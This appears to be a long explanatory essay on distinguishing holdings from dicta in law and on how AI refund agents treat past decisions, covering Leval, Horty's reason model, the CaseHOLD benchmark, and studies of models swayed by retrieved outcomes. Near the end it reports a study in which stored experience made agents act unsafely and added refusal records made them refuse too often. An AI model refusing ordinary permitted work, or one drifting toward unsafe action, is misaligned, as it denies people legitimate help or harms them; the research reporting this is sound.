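| 4, no grills | Dictum | Dictum | Dictum | Dictum |

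Statement 3 answers a question the parties argued about, but the answer went against the winning side. Real judgments often contain such rulings. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court first decided that the president may make certain appointments during a recess within a Senate session, and may fill posts that were already vacant. It then decided that a three-day recess was too short, so the disputed appointments were invalid anyway. The first two rulings are holdings only under the adjudicative model.

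Judges can disagree about which conclusions were steps toward a judgment. In the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act, Chief Justice Roberts concluded that Congress couldn't use its power over interstate commerce to make people buy health insurance, then upheld the requirement as a tax. The result would have been the same if he had reached the opposite conclusion about the commerce power, and Justice Ginsburg saw no reason for him to discuss it. Roberts replied that he had to reach the tax question only because the commerce power didn't support the requirement. On that account, his conclusion about the commerce power was a step toward the judgment, even though it weighed against the requirement he upheld.

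### Two grounds for one result

The inversion test fails when a court gives two reasons that are each sufficient for the result. The rider would go free under either statement 1 or statement 2, so reversing just one of them does not change the result, and the test classifies both as dicta. The court would then have made no law, even though either reason would have been a holding if the court had given it alone.

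Judge Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit raised this objection against a colleague, Judge Tashima, who had defined a holding as what is necessary to the decision. Courts don't treat alternative grounds as dicta. The Supreme Court has said that when a decision rests on two or more grounds, none of them is a dictum. Wambaugh accepted that alternative grounds weren't the strongest kind of authority, but he thought each had some.

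Goodhart reached the usual answer, that both grounds count, but didn't explain why. Abramowicz and Stearns object that his method can't handle two sets of material facts that lead separately to the same result. Their own definition covers this case with the words "path or paths".

Leval (2006), in *Judging Under the Constitution*, offers a useful variant of the inversion test, which is whether reversing the statement would change either the judgment *or the reasoning that supports it*. In his example, two card players dispute who won, one holding three jacks and the other two queens. The court rules for the three jacks and explains that queens beat jacks in equal numbers, but three of a kind always beats a pair. If jacks beat queens, both the result and the reason for it would stand, so the remark about queens is a dictum. In the tricycle case, however, reversing statement 2 would remove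 one of the court's two reasons, so it isn't plainly a dictum under Leval's test. He places such alternative grounds in a grey zone because courts often consider them less carefully.

### How general was the ruling?

A reader who has found the right sentence must still decide how widely it applies. In the Scottish case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. In 1932 the House of Lords decided that, if her account was true, the manufacturer could be liable to her.

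The legal scholar Julius Stone objected to Goodhart's test because facts can be described at different levels of generality. The harmful thing in this case could be described as a snail, a foreign body, or any defect. It came in an opaque bottle of ginger beer, which could also be described as a container of food or drink, or as a product. The defendant could be described as a maker of soft drinks, a manufacturer, or anyone whose carelessness could hurt a stranger. Three levels for each of three facts give 27 possible rulings that fit the facts and the result. They range from a rule about snails in ginger beer to much of the modern law of negligence.

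Goodhart's critic A. W. B. Simpson also argued that a fact becomes material only because of the legal principle the judge applies, so a reader can't get the principle from the facts alone. Goodhart replied that no method could make every precedent determinate. Lücke, who later defended Goodhart's theory, suggests that "material" should mean important for justifying the decision. Readers would then have to return to the court's reasons, as they do under the decisional-path definition.

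The inversion test doesn't settle how general a holding is either, because a proposition can be reversed in more than one way. Suppose the proposition is that all manufacturers owe consumers a duty of care. If the reverse is that none of them do, the woman loses and the proposition is a holding. If the reverse is that *some* don't, she may still win, and the proposition is a dictum. On the second reading, almost any broad reason is unnecessary, since a narrower one would have been enough. Abramowicz and Stearns think this conflicts with practice. In *Hopwood v. Texas* (1996), two of three judges struck down a law school's admissions programme on the broad ground that the school couldn't use race to promote diversity. The third would have used a narrower ground. Abramowicz and Stearns argue that nobody doubted the broad ground was the court's holding.

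### Leval's case against making law in asides

The card-game example comes from a lecture Leval gave while he was a judge on the Second Circuit. His main complaint was that courts increasingly treat dicta as law. One of his arguments rests on the U.S. Constitution, which gives federal courts only the power to decide cases. They make law only because they must decide similar cases the same way, so a statement that plays no part in deciding a case does not make law.

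Leval's practical arguments about dicta would apply in other countries too. The parties have no reason to argue about a point that won't affect who wins, so the court may hear only one side or neither. The court also has no concrete facts to show how the rule would work. Nobody can appeal against a mistaken remark. The other judges on the panel, short of time, check a draft mainly for its result and the reasons supporting it. A judge who states a rule in a dictum doesn't have to face what it does to somebody, as a judge who uses it to decide a case does. Leval writes that he has often looked up a dubious proposition in a lawyer's brief and found that the cited court did say it, but only in passing.

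Leval's evidence is his experience as a judge, not a count of errors. He doesn't want judges to stop writing dicta, which can clarify a subject and help lawyers predict later rulings. In *United States v. Ronder* (1981), a colleague set out a procedure for handling notes from juries during their deliberations. Leval, then a trial judge, followed it for years and never found fault with it. He still thinks the court should have called it a recommendation, because trial judges who believed they had no choice were less likely to think of improvements.

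Leval cites the Ninth Circuit's *Barapind v. Enomoto* (2005), which confirmed the adjudicative model, as an example of what he opposes. The court reprimanded a trial judge for ignoring an earlier panel's discussion of a point that hadn't affected that panel's decision. Supporters of the model wanted to spare lawyers from guessing whether a later panel would call a ruling necessary. One of the 16 Ninth Circuit judges whom Tyler interviewed recalled a general feeling that colleagues had manipulated the distinction between holdings and dicta, reading a holding broadly if they liked the earlier case and dismissing it as dicta if they didn't.

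To test whether the change made a difference, Tyler searched for Ninth Circuit decisions from 1993 to 2013 that mentioned dicta and found 408 in which the court had to decide whether to defer to one of its own precedents. Three readers coded whether the court had followed the earlier statement, rejected it as a dictum, or distinguished it. After 2001, when several judges first proposed the adjudicative model, the court followed such statements significantly more often and rejected them less often. Tyler also examined 314 decisions from the Second Circuit and 275 from the Fifth, which both use the necessity test, and found no significant rise in how often those courts followed such statements.

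The timing fits the change of test, though the search could find only cases in which judges mentioned the distinction. Judges in the Ninth Circuit also began to distinguish precedents more often, which suggests that some had found another way to avoid following statements they disliked. The study measured consistency, so it couldn't show whether the rules judges now followed were good. Tyler accepts that the model gives judges a reason to decide issues they don't need to, which is close to Leval's worry.

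### How often lower courts reject dicta

Lower courts are free to ignore a higher court's dicta but seldom do. In *Dicta, Schmicta*, Klein and Devins (2013) searched the roughly 700,000 American cases that the legal database Westlaw reported for 2008 to 2010. Nearly 14,000 mentioned the distinction between holdings and dicta. A lower court refused to follow a higher court's statement because it was a dictum in only about 220, or fewer than 1 in 3,000 of all the cases. The rate was about 1 in 2,000 in federal district courts, and about 1 in 4,000 in both federal courts of appeals and state courts.

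Those rates make refusal look rarer than it may be, because most of the 700,000 cases probably raised no question about dicta. Judges refused in about 1.6% of the cases that mentioned the distinction. Even that figure doesn't show how often judges followed a dictum they disagreed with. A judge who follows one may find it convincing, and many of the 14,000 mentions may have had nothing to do with a higher court's statement. To measure obedience, a researcher would need to find the cases in which the judge disagreed with a higher court's dictum.

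Some judges have said that a dictum swayed them. In *Myers v. Loudoun County Public Schools* (2005), a father argued that reciting the Pledge of Allegiance in state schools violated the Constitution because the Pledge refers to God. The Supreme Court had never decided the question, although several of its opinions had described the Pledge as acceptable. The court of appeals ruled against him, and one judge wrote that without the Supreme Court's guidance the case could have been extremely close. Kozel, in *Holdings, Dicta, and the Paradigms of Precedent*, sees such cases as a sign that judges also use a broader idea of precedent than the official one. Devins and Klein, in *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?*, studied eighty years of citations by federal trial judges and found a dramatic shift towards deference.

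Whether a statement is a holding or dictum can still decide a case. Federal courts reviewing a state prisoner's conviction may usually rely only on the Supreme Court's holdings. In *Andrew v. White* (January 2025), a court of appeals had declined to treat the Court's earlier statement that unduly prejudicial evidence can make a trial unconstitutional as a holding. The Supreme Court disagreed, because its earlier decision had depended on that principle. Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* uses the case to show that a definition can be simple in the abstract but hard to apply.

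### Dicta of different weight

McAllister (2011) observes that, in practice, dicta range from binding to wholly unpersuasive. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a graded approach in *R v Henry* (2005). Some Canadian courts had read one of its earlier decisions as making everything a majority said binding. The court rejected that reading and explained that a statement's weight decreases with its distance from the holding. Lower courts should accept as authoritative the wider analysis around the holding that the court plainly intends as guidance. Commentary, examples and explanation further from the holding may persuade but don't bind.

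English judges went further with one dictum. The gambler Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million from a London casino by spotting tiny differences in the patterns on the backs of cards, and the casino refused to pay. In *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the UK Supreme Court decided that this was cheating and that cheating at gambling doesn't require dishonesty. That was enough to decide the case, but the justices also rejected the test for dishonesty that criminal courts had used since 1982 and told judges to stop giving it to juries.

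The old test came from the Court of Appeal, which is normally bound by its own decisions. In *R v Barton and Booth* (2020), the same court dropped the test and applied the Supreme Court's replacement. It accepted that the passage in *Ivey* was strictly a dictum, but held that it must obey when the Supreme Court tells courts to abandon an otherwise binding decision and says what to use instead. This narrow exception covers a deliberate instruction from the highest court and wouldn't cover an illustration or an unguarded phrase.

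*Henry* grades a statement mainly by its purpose. *The Holding-Dicta Spectrum* (Michaels, 2017) proposes grading the statements that lead to a judgment by their breadth. It imagines a case about a Great Dane called Slobber, who ruins a family's picnic while playing fetch. The judgment contains or implies six propositions. The broadest is that dogs aren't allowed in the park, and the narrowest is that Slobber may not play fetch there. The narrowest has nearly the force of a binding holding, while the broadest constrains later courts only weakly, so one could still let in a blind visitor's guide dog. A remark that cats aren't allowed would have no force, because the case didn't involve a cat, but a remark that pets aren't allowed would have a little, because it covers Slobber.

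Michaels treats breadth as a rule of thumb, and a court must still look for a difference that justifies an exception. His scale also gives the wrong answer for *Ivey*, where the passage on dishonesty did not affect the result but still became binding. Purpose and breadth therefore need separate attention.

### A result without reasons

All of these tests assume that the court gave reasons. When it gives only a result, Goodhart's method treats every fact in the record as material unless it is plainly irrelevant, so the decision covers little beyond nearly identical cases.

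In 2025 the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed about how much weight lower courts should give to its interim orders, which apply while a case continues. The Court often issues these orders without full argument and with little or no explanation. In *Trump v. Boyle*, a trial judge had reinstated three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but in July the Court allowed the president to remove them while the case continued. The majority relied on a May interim order about two other agencies. It said that such orders don't conclusively settle the legal question but should inform how courts use their discretion in similar cases. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the Court had given very little explanation for the May order itself.

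The dispute intensified in August in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, a case about cancelled research grants. Five justices put part of a trial judge's ruling on hold, relying on an April order in a case about education grants. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, criticised the judge for not following that order. He argued that a decision's reasoning binds lower courts whatever the stage of the case, and that the April order contained reasoning. Justice Jackson replied in dissent that the Court had relied on half a paragraph of reasoning, issued without full briefing or a hearing, to let the government cancel grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

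Gorsuch's argument is stronger for an order that gives a reason, even a brief one, than for a bare result. The instruction in *Boyle* applies to "like" cases, and a trial judge who doesn't know why the Court ruled as it did has little basis for deciding which cases are alike. An unexplained order is still evidence, perhaps strong evidence, of what the higher court will do next, but it doesn't supply a rule.

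### The manager's remark and the agent's denial

The inversion test confirms that the pool remark in Record B is a dictum. The reverse of the remark is that a closed pool would *not* get the same treatment. A manager who believed that would still have refunded the guest with no heating, for the same reasons. The remark is also a dictum under the other three tests, because the guest's case raised no issue about a pool.

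Most of Leval's practical worries apply to the manager's remark. No guest had asked for money because of a pool, so nobody had argued against paying. The manager had no details of an actual closure, and her remark cost the firm nothing when she made it. If she had been about to approve 250 euros, she might have asked whether the listing promised a pool or whether the closure was in January.

Leval's constitutional argument doesn't apply here, because courts make law only by deciding cases, while a firm may let its managers issue general instructions whenever they like. If this manager has that power and wrote "from now on, treat pools the same way", the sentence would be a rule even though it appeared in a decision about heating. "A closed pool would get the same treatment" could be such an instruction or just an illustration. As in *Henry* and *Barton*, the agent has to ask what the author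 meant the sentence to do, but here it must also ask what the firm allows her to do.

Her reasons may matter more than her remark. If she paid because guests shouldn't be charged for things the listing promised and the firm failed to provide, her reasoning also covers a pool, even without the remark. If she paid because nobody can sleep in a freezing house, only the remark supports the new guest.

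The inversion test can't be applied to Record C, the agent's earlier denial, because the test needs a statement to reverse and the record has none. The earlier guest may have reported the fault after the 72-hour deadline, had no proof, or complained about something the agent thought trivial. A missed deadline wouldn't affect the new guest, who reported the closure on day one, but a finding that the complaint was trivial might defeat the new claim. With one sentence of explanation in the record, the agent would have known which reason applied. Without it, even a denial by someone with the power to set refund policy would give the agent little guidance about pools.

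### How well language models pick out holdings

Researchers have used CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from American judgments, to measure how well language models recognise holdings. Judges often follow a citation with a short description in brackets, such as "holding that the search was lawful". Each CaseHOLD question shows a passage from the citing judgment with that description removed. The model must pick the missing description from five options, four of which are similarly worded holdings from other citations.

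Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, ran eight models on the 5,314 test questions. GPT-4o did best, with a macro F1 score of 0.744 out of 1. This measure combines precision and recall and averages them over the five answer positions. To check whether the models had remembered the judgments from their training data, Arvin replaced the case names and citations with invented ones. The score fell only to 0.728.

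By October 2026 the best scores were much higher. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested six models that generate text and four *decision models*, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The best model of each kind chose correctly about 88% of the time.

Demir then replaced the right holding in 1,670 of the questions with a similar one from another case, and added "none of these" as a sixth option to every question. When the right holding was missing, the text-generating models still picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of questions. The most cautious decision model, Jev, did so in 30%. But Jev also chose "none" in 26% of the questions where the right holding was present, while every text-generating model did this in fewer than 8%. The text-generating models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better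 at higher ones.

A second model can catch some of these errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the text-generating models, chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of the questions in a held-out set. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, that rate fell to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

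These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can find a holding in a full judgment. CaseHOLD doesn't show the model the cited judgment. The judge who wrote the citing passage has already read that judgment, chosen the relevant point and put it into one sentence, and the model only has to pick the sentence that fits the passage. The wrong options come from other cases, so the subject matter alone will often rule them out. A reader of the full judgment has to reject dicta from the same case, on the same subject and in the same judge's words, and then choose how broadly to state the holding.

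CaseHOLD's answer key doesn't reliably separate holdings from dicta either. It records what the citing judge called a holding, and Leval warns that judges often write "the court held" when they mean only that the court wrote the statement. A model could therefore score perfectly by learning to repeat that mistake.

Familiarity with well-known cases may also help the models, and they wouldn't have that advantage with a firm's private records. When Demir showed them only the citation, without the passage, the strongest models still chose the right holding about three times in four. Hiding the names and citations but keeping the passage lowered accuracy by at most 5.7 percentage points, so the models could also work from the text, which is all they would have for a manager's decision from last month.

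The refund agent's situation is most like the questions with the right holding removed. None of its five records contains a ruling on closed pools by someone with the power to make one, unless the manager meant her remark as an instruction. An agent required to name the record that settles a claim may pick the nearest match even if none settles it, so its choices need to include "none of these".

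## When a past decision covers a new case

An agent that has identified the ruling in a past decision must still work out whether that ruling covers the new request. A precedent binds a later court only if the two cases match in every *relevant* respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the cases are only similar, a lawyer can argue by analogy from the earlier one, but the analogy doesn't bind the court.

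*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adopts the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that the core problem is working out which similarities and differences are decisive. A search by meaning doesn't do this, and it can miss a decisive fact that takes up only a few words.

### Similar text, different case

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A guest who has rented an apartment for five nights asks for money back because every shower turns cold after about ten minutes. A second request shares most of the same words, but in that case the hot water ran out because the guests had left the tap running for an hour. Those guests have no claim, because the policy doesn't cover problems that guests cause.

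Yao and colleagues put 780 such near-copies, written for 65 requests, into one store and ran a keyword search for each request. For 61 of the 65, the top three results were all near-copies of that request, with facts altered so that the policy called for approval or denial. The search found the most similar texts but could not identify which changes mattered.

Two cases can also be alike in the ways that matter even when their descriptions share almost no words. A broken lift, for a guest who uses a wheelchair, might match the heating failure in Record B on every point the manager cared about, but a search for "lift" could easily miss that record.

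### Three accounts of what a precedent does

Even when a precedent's ruling fits the new facts, a court may *distinguish* it, declining to follow it because of an additional fact in the new case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's trust example, a court ruled that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust, without paying for it, must give it back. Suppose a later recipient also paid nothing but has used the property as security for a loan. A court may let her keep it by ruling that a recipient who has relied on the gift to her disadvantage doesn't have to return it.

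A court that distinguishes must stay within two formal limits:

- **It keeps the earlier conditions.** The new ruling must include every factor in the old one (trust property, a breach of trust, no payment) and add something to them.
- **It preserves the earlier result.** The new ruling, applied to the earlier case, must still support the outcome that the earlier court reached.

The loan passes both, since the first recipient hadn't relied on the gift and would still have to return it. Good faith would fail, because the first recipient had also acted in good faith, and a ruling that good faith is enough would have let her win.

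Even a lower court may distinguish a decision it has no power to overrule. Philosophers disagree about what a precedent must be for this practice to make sense.

On one account, a precedent lays down a rule, much as a statute does, which explains why lawyers take care to separate the holding from the dicta. But then a court that distinguishes a precedent would be amending its rule, and it is unclear why every lower court should be able to narrow the highest court's rules. This would also undercut the usual reason for having rules, which is to treat a class of cases alike despite their differences. Joseph Raz proposed that a later court may make only the changes the earlier court would have made, and Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that courts follow neither restriction in practice.

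Other philosophers think that what binds later courts is the principle that justified the decision. On this view, a court can distinguish a new case whenever the principle doesn't apply to its facts. However, courts also distinguish cases where the principle does apply. For example, the reasons for making people return gifts of trust property still apply to the recipient with the loan, but her reliance on the gift outweighs them. If the principle were binding, analogies would be binding too, because lawyers draw them from the same principles.

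Grant Lamond treats a precedent as a decision about the balance of reasons. The court weighed the facts for and against each side, and later courts must treat that weighing as correct. They may distinguish the precedent because of a fact that it didn't contain, but not because of a fact that was already there, since that would imply that the first court had weighed it wrongly.

A judge who dislikes a precedent might still try to avoid it by pointing to a trivial difference, such as that the new dispute concerns land and the old one concerned jewellery. The reply is that the difference must strengthen the case against the earlier result. If land raises no special concern, the precedent still applies. Larry Alexander, one of the critics, doubts that people can generally make such comparisons.

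An agent may have to act differently depending on which of these accounts it follows. Suppose the heating fails during a July heatwave, and the firm has previously refunded guests whose heating failed. If the old decision laid down a rule, the agent must give a refund unless it has the power to amend the rule. If the decision applied a principle about not leaving guests in the cold, the principle doesn't apply in a heatwave. If it recorded a balance of reasons, the agent has to consider whether warm weather, which nobody weighed before, is a good enough reason to refuse.

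### Horty's reason model

The philosopher John Horty has developed a formal model of weighing reasons, most recently set out in full in *The logic of precedent* (Horty, 2025). The model describes cases in terms of *factors*. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on similar legal reasoning, defines a factor as a legally relevant fact that favours one side, and a case as a set of factors together with the winner. Horty's model also includes the reason for the decision, which is the set of factors favouring the winner that the court treated as sufficient.

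Record B can serve as the precedent, on the assumption that the firm treats managers' decisions as binding. It contains three factors:

- **f1**, for a refund: an essential amenity failed.
- **f2**, for a refund: the guest reported the failure promptly, on the first day.
- **a1**, against a refund: the guest stayed.

Suppose the manager granted the refund because of f1. The model then works as follows:

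1. The only factor against the refund was a1, and f1 was enough to defeat it. The decision therefore ranks f1 above a1.
2. Extra support can't weaken a reason that was already sufficient, so f1 and f2 together also rank above a1.
3. When a new request arrives, the agent considers an outcome and a reason for it. That choice would create rankings in the same way.
4. The agent may make the choice only if none of the new rankings reverses an existing one.

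Suppose a decision rests on a set of factors U, and X is the set of opposing factors in that case. Any set of factors for the winning side that includes all of U then outranks any set of factors drawn from X.

In a new case, a guest's heating failed, and the guest reported it after 60 hours and stayed. The report met the 72-hour deadline in Record A but wasn't prompt, so only f1 and a1 apply. The only reason to refuse a refund is a1, and refusing for that reason would rank a1 above f1, reversing the manager's ranking. The agent must therefore grant the refund. The absence of f2 doesn't matter because the manager didn't rely on it.

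Another guest's case has f1 and a1, but this guest also turned down an offer to move to another home (a2). No earlier decision has compared a2 with f1, so the agent may refuse the refund because of a2, which would rank a2 above f1. It may also refuse because of a1 and a2 together, but not because of a1 alone. Or it may grant the refund because of f1, which would rank f1 above a1 and a2 combined and bind the agent the next time a guest turns down a move.

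The constraint depends on the reason that the manager gave, as the table shows.

| Factors in the new request | If the manager relied on f1 alone | If the manager relied on f1 and f2 together |
|---|---|---|
| f1, f2, a1 | Must grant | Must grant |
| f1, a1 | Must grant | May grant or refuse |
| f1, a1, a2 | May refuse, but the reason must include a2 | May grant or refuse |
| f2, a1 | May grant or refuse | May grant or refuse |

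If a record lists the facts and the outcome but no reason, a cautious agent should use the right-hand column, because it can't tell which of the favourable factors were enough.

The model is consistent with the two formal limits on distinguishing. A ruling that refuses guests with both f1 and a2 keeps f1 and leaves the manager's refund intact, whereas one that refuses guests with f1 and a1 would have defeated that refund too. In an earlier paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proved that two apparently distinct models of precedent are equivalent. He argued that courts are better understood as building a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time, than as creating and modifying rules.

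The model's main limit is that somebody has to choose the factors first. If the firm counts a slow report as a factor against a refund, rather than as the absence of f2, the case of the guest who waited 60 hours has a new opposing factor and the agent may refuse the refund. For the closed pool, the hard part is deciding whether a pool is an essential amenity, and somebody has to do that before the model can be applied.

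The basic model also treats each factor as either present or absent, so two cold nights out of five count the same as one out of fourteen. Horty's book has a chapter on dimensions and magnitudes, which addresses facts that come in degrees.

The model is also permissive, because any new opposing factor, however minor, makes a refusal consistent with past decisions. An agent would still need Lamond's test of whether the difference justifies a different result. The basic model also assumes that past decisions don't contradict each other, which may not be true in a firm with several managers.

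### What recorded outcomes do to a model's decision

Yao and colleagues tested how language models respond to the facts of a past case and to its recorded outcome. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy, Apple's warranty and the U.S. tax authority's rules on penalty relief, and wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four trial decisions, because these were close calls.

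For each request, Yao and colleagues wrote three near-copies whose facts called for approval and three whose facts called for denial. The model decided the original request with three of these near-copies beside it. It saw the same three with "approve" as their recorded outcome, with "deny", and with no outcome. Its instructions were always to apply the written criteria to the verified facts.

DeepSeek approved 51.5% of requests when it saw no past cases. With past cases, its approval rates were as follows:

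| Past cases shown | Marked "deny" | No outcome | Marked "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts called for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Facts called for denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing only the recorded outcomes from deny to approve raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1 points (95% interval 28.7 to 49.0). DeepSeek refused the hot-water request in all six decisions when the near-copies beside it were marked "deny" and approved it in all six when the same near-copies were marked "approve".

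Part of this effect would make sense if the past decisions were binding. If a firm had really paid the guests who left the tap running, a guest with the same complaint who wasn't at fault would have a stronger claim. But correct denials should not count against that guest, because a firm that refuses careless guests for their carelessness has decided nothing about careful ones. DeepSeek's approvals still fell to 32.1% when it was shown near-copies correctly marked "deny", well below the rate with no past cases.

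Yao and colleagues tested two instructions meant to reduce the influence of the recorded outcomes. In a separate run without either instruction, the effect was 39.0 points. It fell to 21.8 points with a warning that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria decide. It fell only to 29.1 points with an order not to rely on recorded decisions at all. The two intervals overlap, so the warning may not be better than the order. Neither instruction removed the effect. On a second set of requests, under invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

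Yao and colleagues also tested three Claude models and three GPT models. In some of the original near-copies, the outcome depended on a different rule from the one that made the request a close call, so they wrote a second set that changed only the facts relevant to that rule. The table gives the effects in percentage points for both sets, and an asterisk marks an effect they did not detect.

| Model | Outcomes changed from deny to approve: original / same-rule set | Facts changed from denial to approval, no outcomes shown: original / same-rule set |
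|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 / +51.9 | −23.8 / −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* / −3.6* | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* / +2.3* | −12.8 / −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes. The study detected no positive effect in Opus and Sol, the largest models of the two families, and Sol moved slightly away from the outcomes in the same-rule set. But an average near zero can hide shifts in both directions. In the same-rule set, "approve" outcomes raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20.

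Models can respond differently when the past decision is a legal precedent. *Judge AI* (2026), a study of language models as judges, found that newer models almost always upheld a decision when precedent required it, whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Their decisions varied more when precedent required them to reverse. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but both suggest that a developer can't assume a model gives past decisions the same weight whichever outcome they support.

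The effect of past outcomes on DeepSeek depended on how closely the past cases resembled the new request. The effect was 39.6 points when DeepSeek saw near-copies of the request, but 6.3 points, too small for the study to detect, when it saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Retrieval by similarity is therefore risky, because it selects the records most likely to sway the model. When Yao and colleagues reversed every outcome in the store and used a keyword search to choose the cases, DeepSeek's approvals shifted 24.9 points towards the wrong outcomes. They still shifted 15.6 points when the store contained none of the request's own near-copies.

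Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift towards the reversed outcomes, but retrieval still affected them. Three people who had not helped write the cases judged 40 of the requests using only the policies, and reached a clear answer on 39. Compared with seeing no cases, seeing retrieved cases with *correct* outcomes lowered agreement with those answers by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 points for Sol.

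### Facts that push the other way

In Horty's model, a case with no outcome creates no ranking, so it shouldn't affect later cases. In the audit, past cases without outcomes did affect later decisions, in the opposite direction from what a designer might expect. For all six Claude and GPT models, approval rates were 13 to 41 points lower when requests appeared beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial.

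For example, DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in all six decisions when it appeared beside weak claims, such as a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. It refused the same request every time it appeared beside strong claims, such as a home with no running water, and one of its explanations called the hot-water problem a minor inconvenience.

Yao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. In *discriminative inference*, the model identifies something the strong claims have and the new request lacks, then treats the difference as important whether or not it matters under the policy. This would be a careless form of distinguishing. In *contrast bias*, the strong claims raise the standard the model applies, so an ordinary claim looks weak by comparison.

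The data fit a raised bar a little better than a fact-by-fact comparison, but the study wasn't designed to separate the two, and the data don't settle which is right. If the models were detecting real weaknesses, one might expect a larger effect on requests that the human judges would deny. For DeepSeek the effect was almost the same, at −25.0 points for those requests and −24.6 for the ones the judges would approve. An effect of −16.7 points also remained when the cases were near-copies of a different request.

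Records can still affect an agent's decisions after their outcomes are deleted from the store. Sol agreed with the human judges in 94.9% of decisions when it saw no past cases, and less often in every test where it saw past cases without their outcomes.

These effects apply to close calls, and the requests were chosen as close calls for DeepSeek, so the figures for the other models depend on that choice. In 34 further decisions on each request, approval rates stayed between 25% and 75% for only 24 of the 65, although recorded outcomes had a similar effect on the rest. Yao and colleagues used only nine policies and wrote the stored cases themselves instead of taking them from a firm's files. They tested the two instructions only on DeepSeek. The past cases gave facts and a one-word outcome but no reasons, so the audit can't show whether a sentence of explanation would help a model recognize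 that a denial didn't apply.

### Agents that follow their own past

An agent's own outputs can become its precedents. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. They call this *experience-following*.

The figures below come from a 2025 preprint by Xiong and colleagues, who tested three agents running mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified types of network attack. The researchers compared four policies for what an agent added to its memory after each task: nothing, every result, only results that a language model judged to be good, or only results that passed a comparison with the correct answer. Each agent started with the same small memory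 under every policy.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that passed the comparison | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The health-records agent performed worse when it added every new record to its memory than when it added none, even though adding them all gave it about 2,400 records instead of 100. It repeated mistakes from its stored records and then saved those repeated mistakes as new records.

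Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so the similarity between inputs and outputs doesn't by itself prove that the agents were copying. Xiong and colleagues ran a more convincing test, in which the driving agent retrieved the same records but with the stored paths replaced by correct ones. The agent using its own stored paths did worse than the corrected version from the start, and the gap widened over time if it stored everything or relied on the model's judgment. When they added errors to the starting memory, performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new.

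A correct past answer can be a poor precedent for a task that only looks the same, so refusing to store wrong answers solves only part of the problem. Some records closely matched a new task but led to a quite different output, and according to the published abstract, even "seemingly correct executions" can mislead.

Xiong and colleagues tracked how well the agent did when it used such records. They deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it more than a minimum number of times and the average quality of the resulting outputs was too low. When they judged quality against the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged quality instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model's errors affected deletion as well as storage.

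An agent can also learn the wrong general lesson from a store of correct results. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe in high-risk situations. The stored records mostly showed requests being carried out, which strengthened the agents' tendency to act rather than refuse. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm but made agents refuse too often.

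Record C, the refund agent's unexplained denial, could start a similar chain. If the agent retrieves it when handling the closed-pool request, denies that request too and stores the denial, the next guest who asks for a refund over a closed pool will have two past denials against them, the second copied from the first.

### Choosing precedents before deciding

Past decisions can still improve accuracy. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, developed a procedure, first released as a preprint in 2023, that separates the choice of precedents from the final decision:

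1. **Retrieve.** A search by meaning finds the 15 past cases most similar to the new one.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply.
3. **Decide.** The most common outcome among the selected precedents becomes the decision. If there is a tie, the outcome of the most similar case wins.

Chen and Zhang compared this with decisions based on written guidelines. One task was to keep or remove comments in three communities on the discussion site Reddit. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as one of two groups would. One group had often seen toxic posts without being a target, and the other had also been a target. The study had 95 human participants, and GPT-4 Turbo carried out the automated version. A decision counted as correct if it matched the community moderators' actual decision or the group's average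 rating.

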